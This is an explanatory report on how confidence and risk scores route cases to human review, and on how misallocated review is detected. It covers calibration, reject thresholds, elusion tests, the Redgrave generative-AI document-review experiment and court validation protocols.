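# How institutions use model confidence scores to allocate human review, and how misallocation is detected

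## How a model's score decides which cases people check

Many institutions have more cases than their staff can examine, so they use software to choose which ones people check. Examples include a law firm searching a million e-mails for evidence, a bank whose systems raise thousands of money-laundering alerts, a hospital screening healthy women for breast cancer, and a tax authority picking returns to audit. A statistical model gives each case a score, and the institution sets a cut-off. Staff examine the cases on one side of it, while those on the other side go through with little or no human attention. This saves a great deal of labour, and it works well as long as the score is a good guide to where human attention would help most. When the score is a poor guide, people spend their time on the wrong cases and miss mistakes in the cases that go through.

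### Confidence scores and risk scores

A confidence score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely its own output is to be right. For example, software that reads invoices might return a total of £1,250 with a confidence of 0.98. A risk score is an estimate of how likely a case is to be what the institution is looking for, such as a suspicious payment or a tumour.

On a yes-or-no question, risk and confidence scores can be converted into each other. If a scan has a cancer risk of 0.03, the answer "no cancer" has a 0.97 chance of being right. A risk of 0.97 gives the same confidence in the answer "cancer", and confidence is lowest around 0.5. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), if handing a case to a person is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the software should answer "yes" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answer "no"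 when it is below 0.2, and leave the rest to the person. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore both get a "yes".

A review threshold is the score at which a case switches between human review and no review, or between more review and less. Tasks where software may act on a confident "yes" by itself suit two thresholds, with people reviewing the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out where to set the two thresholds when staff can handle only a fixed number of cases. It finds that overall accuracy is highest when staff review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, assuming they never make mistakes. Hospitals and banks tend to need only one threshold, because a person checks every apparent positive before anybody operates on a patient or reports a customer. The unreviewed cases are then all apparent negatives.

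### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers, so about nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. Ranking depends only on whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect order, and 0.5 is no better than random order.

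In a simple example, two models process the same ten records and get the same two wrong. Model A gives all ten a confidence of 0.8. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, since eight in ten answers are right, but they are useless for choosing what to check. A clerk with time for two records would have to pick at random and would find 0.4 errors on average. Model B gives the eight correct records 0.60 and the two wrong ones 0.55. These scores are badly calibrated, because every answer at 0.60 is right. Even so, a clerk who checks the two lowest-scored records finds both errors.

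*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) uses weather forecasts to show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be less useful than a slightly miscalibrated one. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. A second forecast says 0% or 100% on nearly every day and is right each time. On the few remaining days it says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. This forecast is slightly miscalibrated, but nobody would make worse decisions by using it instead of the first. A model that ranks cases well can have much larger calibration errors. A review of models for a parasitic disease, *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, points out that a model could put the risk of death at 20%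 when it is really 2% and still rank patients perfectly.

Whether an institution needs calibration as well as good ranking depends on how it sets its threshold. A firm that has staff to review 20,000 documents, and gives them the 20,000 with the lowest scores, relies on ranking alone. Halving every score wouldn't change which documents they review. A firm that reviews everything scored under 0.9 also needs calibration, so that a score of 0.9 means the model is right about 90% of the time. Using Model B, that firm would review all ten records, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would review none. Researchers check the calibration of prediction models far less often than their ranking, according to *Calibration*, a 2019 article on medical risk estimates.

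In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a test of automatic text labelling, confidence scores ranked the answers usefully on most tasks, but high scores overstated accuracy on the median task. The researchers had set what they considered a minimal bar: on the median task, answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more should be right at least 85% of the time. The median was only 82.4%, even after they left out one task, on empathy.

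Miscalibration is fairly easy to repair. With a sample of checked answers, an engineer can fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into the observed accuracy. Poor ranking is harder to repair. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change which cases are accepted, for a given number of acceptances. In their image-recognition experiments, a standard correction that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant improved calibration but left the quality of the selection largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks did improve the selection, because averaging changes the order. They also found that when new data drifted away from the training data, as with cancer-detection images from a different hospital system, the ranking got worse and high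 scores no longer corresponded to easy cases.

### Where the remaining errors lie

Suppose software produces 100,000 outputs and the institution accepts the 80,000 with the highest confidence scores without human review. Of these, 2% are wrong. People review the other 20,000, of which 15% are wrong, and catch 80% of those errors.

| | Accepted unseen | Reviewed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
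| Wrong at first | 1,600 (2%) | 3,000 (15%) | 4,600 (4.6%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Still wrong at the end | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |

Of the 2,200 errors left, 73% are in outputs that nobody opened. The 2% in the first column is the false omission rate, the share of outputs accepted without review that contain an error. It looks small because its denominator, the number of unopened outputs, is large. Recall, the share of all errors that the whole process finds, is 2,400 out of 4,600, or 52%. The process can therefore miss nearly half of all errors in a month when 98% of unopened outputs are correct. Ordinary review yields only the figures in the second column, so the 1,600 errors in unopened outputs stay unknown unless someone samples those outputs.

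The 73% does not by itself mean that people are checking the wrong things. Each review in the reviewed pile catches 0.12 errors on average (15% times 80%), while a review in the accepted pile would catch 0.016, so on average the reviewers are checking the right pile. But some groups of accepted outputs may have far more errors than the average. Suppose 4,000 of the accepted outputs came from handwritten forms and a quarter of those are wrong, which accounts for 1,000 of the 1,600 errors. Reviewing them would catch 0.2 errors each, so moving 4,000 average reviews to the handwritten forms would catch 800 errors and miss 480 that are currently caught. The current allocation is therefore an example of misallocated review, which is human attention spent where it prevents less harm than it would among cases that got less of it or none.

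Better ranking would help more than that. By the benchmark that Rabanser and Papernot use, a model that is right 95.4% of the time could in principle rank cases so well that all 80,000 unreviewed answers were correct. Reviewers would then see all 4,600 errors and leave 920 uncorrected. No real score ranks cases that well, partly because some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible model would sometimes get them wrong.

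The 80% catch rate is probably too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of software that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the ratings they checked. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. At a 44% catch rate, the reviewers in the worked example would catch 1,320 errors, and 3,280 would remain across the reviewed and unreviewed cases. The unreviewed cases would contain 49% of the remaining errors, down from 73%, but only because the reviewers would miss more errors in the cases they checked.

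### When review is worth its cost

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for when a person should look. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss if a wrong one gets through, c the cost of reviewing it, and r the error rate left after review. Accepting the output unseen has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c and still leaves an expected loss of rL. Review is the cheaper choice when c + rL is less than (1 − q)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives

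q < 1 − r − c/L.

With r = 0.01, c = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97. An output with a 0.96 chance of being right costs 2 on average if it goes through unreviewed and 1.5 if someone reviews it, so it should be reviewed. At 0.98 the figures are 1 and 1.5, so it should go through without review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simpler version that assumes perfect reviewers, in which an answer goes to a person when its chance of being faulty exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. An answer with a 30% chance of a fault should be reviewed if that ratio is 0.20 but not if it is 0.40.

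The idea is much older than current software. C. K. Chow of IBM, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* in 1970, building on his 1957 paper. Both are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow let the machine reject a pattern, leaving it for a rescan or manual inspection, instead of giving an answer. The best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer is under 1 − t, where t is how much more a rejection costs than a correct answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. If a correct answer costs zero, an error costs L, and a rejection costs c + rL, then t is r + c/L, which gives Lonkar's rule.

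Chow also showed that rejecting more cases brings diminishing returns. The first rejections remove errors efficiently, but the last few errors take a great many rejections to remove. He further showed that if the probabilities are true, an institution can calculate its error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without anyone identifying any errors. In practice, it is doubtful whether the probabilities are true. Suppose the 80,000 accepted outputs above have an average stated confidence of 0.99. The calculation would then give 800 errors, half the real number, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake.

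Chow's policy minimises cost only when every error costs the same, a condition few documents meet. With r at 0.01, c at 1 and L varying by field, a description field where an error costs 5 has a threshold of 0.79, and a payment amount where an error costs 1,000 has a threshold of 0.989. A single threshold of 0.97 would send people thousands of descriptions not worth their time and let through payments they should have checked. If an error costs about the same as a review, the formula gives a threshold near zero and review is never worth its cost. Lonkar concludes that no single threshold is generally best across fields.

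The other quantities vary too. A fixed r is a simplification, since reviewers who see more errors probably miss more. If they instead catch a constant share d of the errors they see, review is worthwhile when q is below 1 − c/(dL). With c = 1 and L = 50, that threshold is 0.975 for reviewers who catch 80% of errors and about 0.955 for those who catch 44%, so fewer cases are worth sending to weaker reviewers. The cost c depends on how busy reviewers are, because time spent on one draft delays everything behind it in the queue. A threshold set in a quiet month can therefore be wrong in a busy one. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a draft's risk of error must be higher to justify review when reviewers are congested.

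### Four ways that review goes to the wrong cases

Review goes wrong when the score ranks cases poorly, when the threshold for review is too high or too low, when the score predicts the wrong quantity, or when reviewers defer to the score. An institution can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may not fix another.

When a score ranks answers poorly, wrong answers are mixed in with right ones at the top of the scale, and raising the threshold removes them only by also sending many right answers to review. This can happen even when the score is informative. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared software marks with official human marks. On the theory questions of one exam, the two differed by an average of 5.3% where the software's confidence was high and 27.1% where it was medium or low. But accepting every high-confidence part that had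 no review flag would have meant accepting 1,724 of the exam's 1,898 parts, including 87 whose marks were more than one point away from the human mark.

Tuning a threshold on too little data can put it in the wrong place. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system in which people look at every page, and the model's confidence determines how thoroughly. The lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on the validation pages was 0.965. On fresh test pages it gave 98.7%, so nearly a third more errors got through than planned. The deployed threshold was a more cautious 0.99. Of the 2,702 pages that passed it, 19 were wrong, and 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review. A higher threshold also adds to reviewers' workload because fewer pages pass. A threshold of 0.989 passed 54.5% of the pages, compared with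 70.2% at 0.965.

A single threshold can also be right on average and wrong for every group, if the score runs high for some kinds of case and low for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000 on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured the gain on a recent model, with the cost of a wrong accepted answer set at 1. Accepting everything cost 0.306 per item. Separate cut-offs for separate groups of answers saved up to 0.028 per item over one cut-off on the raw scores. Recalibrating each group and then using one cut-off saved about the same. (Recalibration helps here, despite what Rabanser and Papernot show, because correcting each group by a different amount changes the order between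 groups.)

A score that predicts the wrong quantity is harder to spot because it may accurately predict something else. In Lonkar's example, software reads the characters of a number on a bank statement correctly and gives that reading a high confidence score, but puts the number in the credit column when it belongs under debit. The score covers only the characters, so it doesn't show whether the entry the bank acts on is correct.

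Institutions usually send people the cases where the model is least sure, but people may struggle with those cases too. A doctor may also misread a blurred image, for example. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer et al., 2019) argues that review should go where the expected human error is lowest relative to the model's. The paper tests this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease in diabetics. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone 4%. Dividing the images between doctors and the algorithm, and spending the doctors' saved time on the images they still reviewed, lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so any time doctors spent on those was wasted.

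The last problem is that the person who checks a case may defer to the model when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated and erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. Other studies disagree about how common such deference is. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*,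 a pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses, and they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less. That paper also discusses a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

Reviewers may also notice an error without correcting it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21% of their own ratings where the software's rating contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so recognising the errors made little difference to the ratings they gave. The score may even affect reviewers who never see it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that sorting scans by risk changes how radiologists read them, because an unusually high proportion of cancers in a pile can unconsciously change how readily they flag a cancer.

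## Document review in litigation: an experiment on 45,004 documents

In a civil lawsuit in the United States, Ireland or England, each side can demand documents from the other. A demand describes a category, such as everything about how an insurer estimated its reserves, and the side that holds the files must search them and hand over whatever fits. Lawyers call these documents "responsive", which for most purposes means relevant. The side that asked cannot search the files itself, so it depends on its opponent to search properly. In US federal courts, a lawyer must certify that the search was reasonable. The rules also limit the search to what is proportionate to the case, so it doesn't have to find every responsive document.

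Reviewers can seldom read every document. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that someone who reads 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million. Keyword searches are quicker, but people are bad at judging how much these searches miss. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20%.

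### How active learning picks what people read

Many large reviews now use active learning, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions while they work. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo developed an influential version and helped produce much of the evidence on whether such reviews succeed. Their paper *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* used simulated reviews to compare training the software on randomly chosen documents with training it on documents picked by a search or by the model itself. Reviewers found more of the relevant documents with less reading when the model picked the ones it rated most likely to be relevant.

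In the Irish lawsuit that O'Halloran and colleagues studied, lawyers started each review with at least five relevant and five irrelevant documents. The model uses examples like these to score every document by how likely it is to be relevant. The software gives the highest-scoring documents to reviewers, who mark each one relevant or not. The model then retrains on those marks and rescores the remaining documents, and the software gives reviewers the ones that now score highest. Reviewers continue until relevant documents become rare, and the Irish team's rule was to stop once fewer than 5% were relevant in each of three consecutive batches of 200. Nobody reads the remaining documents, and the other side never receives them.

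This is a risk score, and the review threshold is the score reached when the reviewers stop, so it depends on their own relevance marks. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes four barristers in the same lawsuit who worked on one request at a similar pace. In the 39th batch, one barrister was still marking 97% of documents relevant, while two others were down to 15% and 3% and the fourth had already finished. The first barrister had drifted to a much broader idea of relevance and continued to batch 52. The same stopping rule can therefore leave very different numbers of documents unread, depending on the reviewer.

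### The elusion test

When a review stops, someone has to check whether the unread pile still holds much of value. The usual check is the elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the unread documents and count the relevant ones. If N documents are unread and a share e of the sample is relevant, about eN relevant documents have eluded the review. If reviewers marked R documents relevant along the way, the estimate of recall is

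recall = R / (R + eN).

The share e is the false omission rate of the unread pile. The formula treats every reviewer decision as correct. It counts all of R, the documents reviewers marked relevant, as found, and it leaves out the documents they marked not relevant. A relevant e-mail that a reviewer rejected by mistake is therefore counted as neither found nor missed.

Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers on document review, gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. A party has five million documents, and reviewers have read one million of them. An independent check then samples the documents the reviewers marked relevant, those they marked not relevant, and those they never read. Some US judges have ordered checks of this design.

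| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

(The article prints a total of 530,000, but its parts sum to 605,000, which is the figure its calculation uses.)

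The elusion test uses only the unread sample and gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Nearly all of the drop comes from documents wrongly marked "not relevant". Correcting only those marks would give 40%, while correcting only the wrong "relevant" marks would give 74%.

Forrest assumed a high error rate, with reviewers rejecting 57% of the 525,000 relevant documents they see. If 5% of the documents they rejected were relevant instead of 40%, recall would be 66%, still ten percentage points below the elusion estimate.

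A larger elusion sample would not help. Finding 40 relevant documents among 2,000 means, with 95% confidence, that the unread pile holds between about 57,000 and 108,000 of them. That puts the elusion estimate of recall between 70% and 81%, still far above 37%. The statistical margin covers only random sampling error within one pile. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, add that lawyers often misread the margin itself. A random sample of 2,400 documents estimates the share of relevant documents in the sampled pile to within two percentage points, but the margin on recall can be several times larger. They think such samples may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

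### Earlier evidence from an Irish lawsuit

The administrators of a failed Irish insurer sued its former auditors for about $1 billion, in a case with more than 300 million documents. Before relying on Cormack and Grossman's software, the administrators wanted evidence that it was at least as good as a leading commercial tool, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's. Ten barristers reviewed 169,000 documents for ten broad requests, once with each tool.

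For six of the requests, an independent assessor then read a stratified sample (separate random samples from each pile) without knowing how the barristers had marked the documents. The team also ran the commercial tool's recommended elusion test twice on the same sample, first with the original reviewers and then with different ones. The table gives the resulting estimates of the tool's recall. The last two columns give stratified estimates for the same reviews, as printed in two papers from the same team.

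| Request | Elusion, original reviewers | Elusion, other reviewers | Stratified, O'Halloran and colleagues | Stratified, Harbison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

According to O'Halloran and colleagues' figures, the original reviewers' elusion test overstated recall on five requests by 16 to 36 percentage points. It understated recall on request 4 by 14 points, which Forrest's summary omits. With Harbison and colleagues' figures, the gap on request 3 is one point instead of 20. The other four overestimates are at least 15 points in both papers.

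Rejected documents are only part of the explanation. Harbison and colleagues report that the commercial tool never showed reviewers many of the documents they found relevant with Cormack and Grossman's tool. Those documents stayed in the unread pile, where an elusion sample should have revealed them. It failed at least partly because the people reading the sample knew that the review was nearly over and that these documents were supposed to be irrelevant, and every relevant one they found would lower the score for their own work. Request 6 was worded so vaguely that readers could justify rejecting almost anything, and the two elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%. But reviewers using Cormack and Grossman's tool found more relevant documents for the same request after about a third as much reading.

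Using new reviewers did not reliably fix this. On request 7, their estimate was further from the stratified figure than the original reviewers' estimate. On request 9, the two groups read the same sample and produced estimates of 91% and 40%. When relevant documents are rare, changing a few judgments in the sample can move the estimate that far, because the sample results are scaled up to a huge number of unread documents.

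Grossman and Cormack co-wrote both papers, and the team ran the tests to persuade a court to accept their software. The lawsuit settled before the programme was complete, so four requests have no stratified estimate. The evidence against the elusion test is stronger than the evidence for any one tool, because it comes from comparing two measurements of the same review. But it is limited to one lawsuit, and the stratified figures depend on one assessor's judgment of relevance.

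### The Redgrave experiment

In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave LLP published a working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. They ran two separate reviews of the same 45,004 documents, which came from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Documents that only discussed opioid sales did not qualify.

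One review used Relativity's active learning tool. The review company Cimplifi supplied 24 contract reviewers, who spent 1,123 hours on it over seven business days. The other used Relativity's aiR for Review, in which a language model reads every document against written instructions and labels it. One lawyer spent about 18 hours on that review. Afterwards, a subject-matter expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and judged 73 of them relevant. Both reviews are measured against those 73 documents. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

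| | Active learning with 24 reviewers | Generative AI with one lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 1,123 | 18 |
| Documents selected, of the 1,000 | 120 | 224 |
| Relevant documents found, of the 73 | 47 | 64 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 64% (52% to 75%) | 88% (78% to 94%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 39% (30% to 48%) | 29% (23% to 35%) |
| Relevant share of what it left out | 3% | 1% |

Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. The AI found more of the documents the expert considered relevant, but it also selected nearly twice as many documents overall, and most of the extra ones were irrelevant by the expert's standard. Over the whole collection it would have selected about 10,000 documents, and the 18 hours do not include anyone reading them. At the human team's pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour, checking them all would add roughly 250 to 330 hours. The total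 would still be far less than 1,123 hours, but the time saved would be roughly 70% to 75%, not the advertised 98%.

Recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in the expert's sample, and there were 73 of those. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.644 × 0.356 / 73), or 5.6 percentage points, for the human team's recall. Doubling that gives a margin of about 11 points either way. The more exact intervals in the table come from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), a reanalysis of Redgrave's data. To get the margin down to three points, the expert would have needed about 1,000 relevant documents, which at this rate means reading nearly 14,000. The two intervals for recall still do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 64% and 88%, but this does not establish that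 the technology caused it.

The active learning workflow had also passed its own elusion test. The team sampled the documents that the software had not sent to reviewers and found none relevant, and the tool reported 100% recall. Keeling and his co-authors write that the 100% and 64% figures "answer different questions".

### Where the missing documents went

The human team's workflow lost 26 of the 73 documents that the expert judged relevant. According to Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, the software served 34,409 documents to the reviewers, including 71 of the 73 relevant ones (about 97%), and left 10,595 unserved. So two of the 26 lost documents never reached the reviewers because of their scores, and the reviewers read and rejected the other 24.

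Recall is then the product of two shares. The software delivered 71 of 73 relevant documents to a reviewer (97%), and the reviewers recognised 47 of those 71 (66%), which gives a recall of 64%. The elusion test bears only on the first share. Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article makes the same point about longer chains: if keyword searches find 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the ones the software finds, the whole process finds 42%.

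By the expert's standard, the perfect elusion score was slightly off. Two relevant documents in a sample of 1,000 suggest about 90 in the unserved pile, though an estimate based on two documents could easily be several times too high or too low. The rejected pile was the bigger problem, because about 3.7% of it was relevant by the same standard, compared with 0.9% of the unserved pile. A rejected document read a second time would therefore have been about four times as likely to be relevant as an unserved document read for the first time.

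The reviewers read 76% of the collection, so even reading documents in random order would have found about 76% of the relevant ones. Excluding only a quarter of the documents is an easy test of a score. In Forrest's example the software leaves 80% of the documents unread, as is often necessary in reviews of millions of documents, and the Redgrave figures are of little use for estimating how many relevant documents would be missed at that level.

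Wrong marks can also damage the score, because the model trains on them. When a reviewer rejects a relevant memo, the software learns to rank similar memos lower. The damage in this experiment was evidently small, since the software failed to serve few of the relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman also trained another of their own tools on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' marks, and its selections agreed with the expert slightly better than the reviewers' own marks did. A model can average out some of the reviewers' mistakes if they are scattered, but not if they come from a shared misunderstanding.

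It is also uncertain whether the 24 rejections were mistakes. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that two people both mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant. The overlap between the expert and the contract reviewers was 0.32, within the range of 0.16 to 0.35 between different professionals in earlier studies they cite. Their 2021 article describes about 65% recall and 65% precision as a good result, roughly what one expert would score when judged against another expert's marks. The contract reviewers had almost exactly 65% recall but only 39% precision, so they selected many documents that the expert would not have. Poor instructions, poor reading and honest disagreement could each produce that pattern, and a single expert's marks are not enough to distinguish between them.

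### Comparing the two workflows on the same task

Cormack and Grossman mainly object that the headline figures measure different tasks. The 64% includes only documents that the software showed to a person who then accepted them, while the 88% includes everything the AI selected, without human review. They therefore recalculated recall for both workflows with and without the contract reviewers' decisions.

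| | Active learning | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if contract reviewers have the final say | 64% | about 60% |
| Recall if everything the software picks goes out | 97% | 88% |

By this calculation the AI's advantage disappears. But the second row makes active learning look better than it is, because to get 97% recall the firm would have to hand over all 34,409 served documents, about 9% of which would be relevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that reviewing so many would probably be disproportionate. In the first row, which is more informative, the contract reviewers rejected about 20 of the 64 relevant documents that the AI had selected. Having the same reviewers check the AI's selections would have lost most of its gain.

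Those 20 documents also suggest a better use of reviewers' time, which is to have a senior lawyer read only the documents on which the AI and the contract reviewers disagreed. That lawyer would have seen most of the 26 relevant documents that the human workflow lost, because the AI had selected most of them. Whether the lawyer would have recognised them as relevant depends on how closely the lawyer's idea of relevance matched the expert's.

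The 88% also depends on counting documents as selected when the tool labelled them "marginal" or returned an error. If only the labels "responsive" and "highly responsive" count, overlap with the expert rises from 0.28 to 0.42, the highest of any method in the comparison, but recall falls. These are the tool's two practical cut-offs, and Cormack and Grossman see no principled way to choose between them. With a conventional relevance score, a firm can set the threshold at the point where the extra documents no longer justify the extra reading.

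### The expert's ten changed calls

After the blind reading, Redgrave showed the expert 151 documents that the expert had judged irrelevant but the AI had selected. This time he could see the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten of his judgments to relevant and six to "borderline".

Robert Keeling, in *Results Are In*, presents this as the AI helping an expert catch documents he had missed. Keeling points out that the expert kept his original call in most cases, which suggests he was not simply deferring to the AI. If the ten new calls are right, there were at least 83 relevant documents in the sample, and the expert's first reading found 88% of them. The legal-technology analyst Neil Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, notes that this is about the same recall as the AI the expert was grading.

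Cameron also takes seriously the other reading, that the expert changed his mind because the AI's reasons were fluent. No second expert judged whether the ten changes were correct. Nobody showed the expert arguments against documents he had marked relevant, so the exercise could only add relevant documents, and only ones that the AI had already selected. Accepting all ten changes would raise the AI's recall to 74 out of 83, or 89%. The human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had also selected.

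His change of mind is weak evidence for either reading, because people revise such calls without any prompting. In earlier work that Cormack and Grossman cite, one expert judged the same documents twice, and the overlap between his two sets of marks was between 0.60 and 0.81. The expert in this experiment might have made some of his ten changes just from rereading the documents. Persuasion is also a real possibility, as the mammogram experiment with planted wrong suggestions showed. To separate correction from persuasion, the firm could have had him reread some documents with no reasons attached and others with reasons for the opposite call, and then asked a second expert to judge the changes blind.

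### Who has a stake in the result

Relativity sells both tools in the experiment, but the generative AI product is newer, and Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the paper as an independent study showing a 98% cut in review hours. Keeling's own account of the results appears on Relativity's blog. Relativity had previously worked with a company with a related name, Redgrave Data, and its *Beyond the Bar* advertises their joint evaluation of early versions of the same AI product.

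Cimplifi ran the human review. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant. The reviewers did not know that they were part of a study, which removes one possible bias, but they worked under Redgrave's supervision. Cimplifi also sells AI-enabled review, so a poor result for the traditional method did it little commercial harm.

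The critics have interests too. Cormack and Grossman developed the methods that perform best in their reanalysis. Forrest's clients are mostly plaintiffs, who gain when courts demand stricter checks from the companies they sue. Cameron has a forthcoming article on how to validate AI-assisted review.

Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman the case data, and their recalculation reproduces the headline figures. The two sides disagree about what the figures mean and how far they apply to other cases. The experiment covers one set of documents, one human team and one attempt at instructing the AI. The opioid lawsuits were heavily publicised, so results from this archive may not hold for a little-known dispute. Redgrave has kept its instructions to the AI confidential, so outsiders can recheck the scoring but cannot repeat the AI half of the experiment.

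## Court rulings on how document review must be checked

No federal rule in the United States says what share of the relevant documents a search must find. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues complain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law journal article with three authors from Relativity, that federal courts have ruled on the question too rarely and too narrowly to give lawyers a standard for judging their own searches. Judges usually take it up only when the two sides can't agree on a protocol (the written plan for handling electronic documents) or when one side suspects that the other is handing over too little. Some judges make the producing party, which hands over the documents, show that its check is sound, while others make the requesting party show first that something is missing.

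### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert ordered a check of the document review in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.* (2018), a set of antitrust claims against chicken producers. A later court adopted that check as its model. Maura Grossman served as special master, an outside expert who helps the court with technical disputes.

Once a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it divides the collection into three groups and samples each at random. It draws 500 documents from those the review marked responsive, 500 from those a person read and marked not responsive, and 2,000 from those the software excluded from human review. A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 in one mixed batch, without knowing which group a document came from or how it was marked before. The elusion tests in the Irish lawsuit lacked this safeguard.

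If the piles hold N₁, N₂ and N₃ documents, and the expert finds shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of their samples responsive, then

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃).

Forrest's invented example used these piles and sample sizes, and its recall of 37% has a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points.

The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but the number and importance of the missed documents also count. If the rejected or unread piles still hold many responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the party may have to repeat the check. A party that uses only human readers must pass nearly the same check, which samples 2,500 documents from the rejected pile.

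The protocol has two gaps. First, the expert works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. The other side receives the expert's call on every sampled document and copies of the responsive ones that the review missed, but not the documents the expert called irrelevant. If the expert and the reviewers share too narrow an idea of relevance, the recall estimate will not reveal it. Second, the protocol covers only documents that survived earlier filtering, such as keyword searches, on the assumption that this filtering was adequate.

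### The Uber and insulin orders

A later order partly closed both gaps. In *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose between draft protocols from Uber and from passengers who had sued it over sexual assaults. Uber proposed to disclose its recall and decide for itself whether to search further. The plaintiffs wanted both the numbers behind the recall figure and a check in which their own reviewers would read every non-privileged document in the sample without knowing how Uber had marked it. Uber objected that this would let its opponents see and influence too much of its search.

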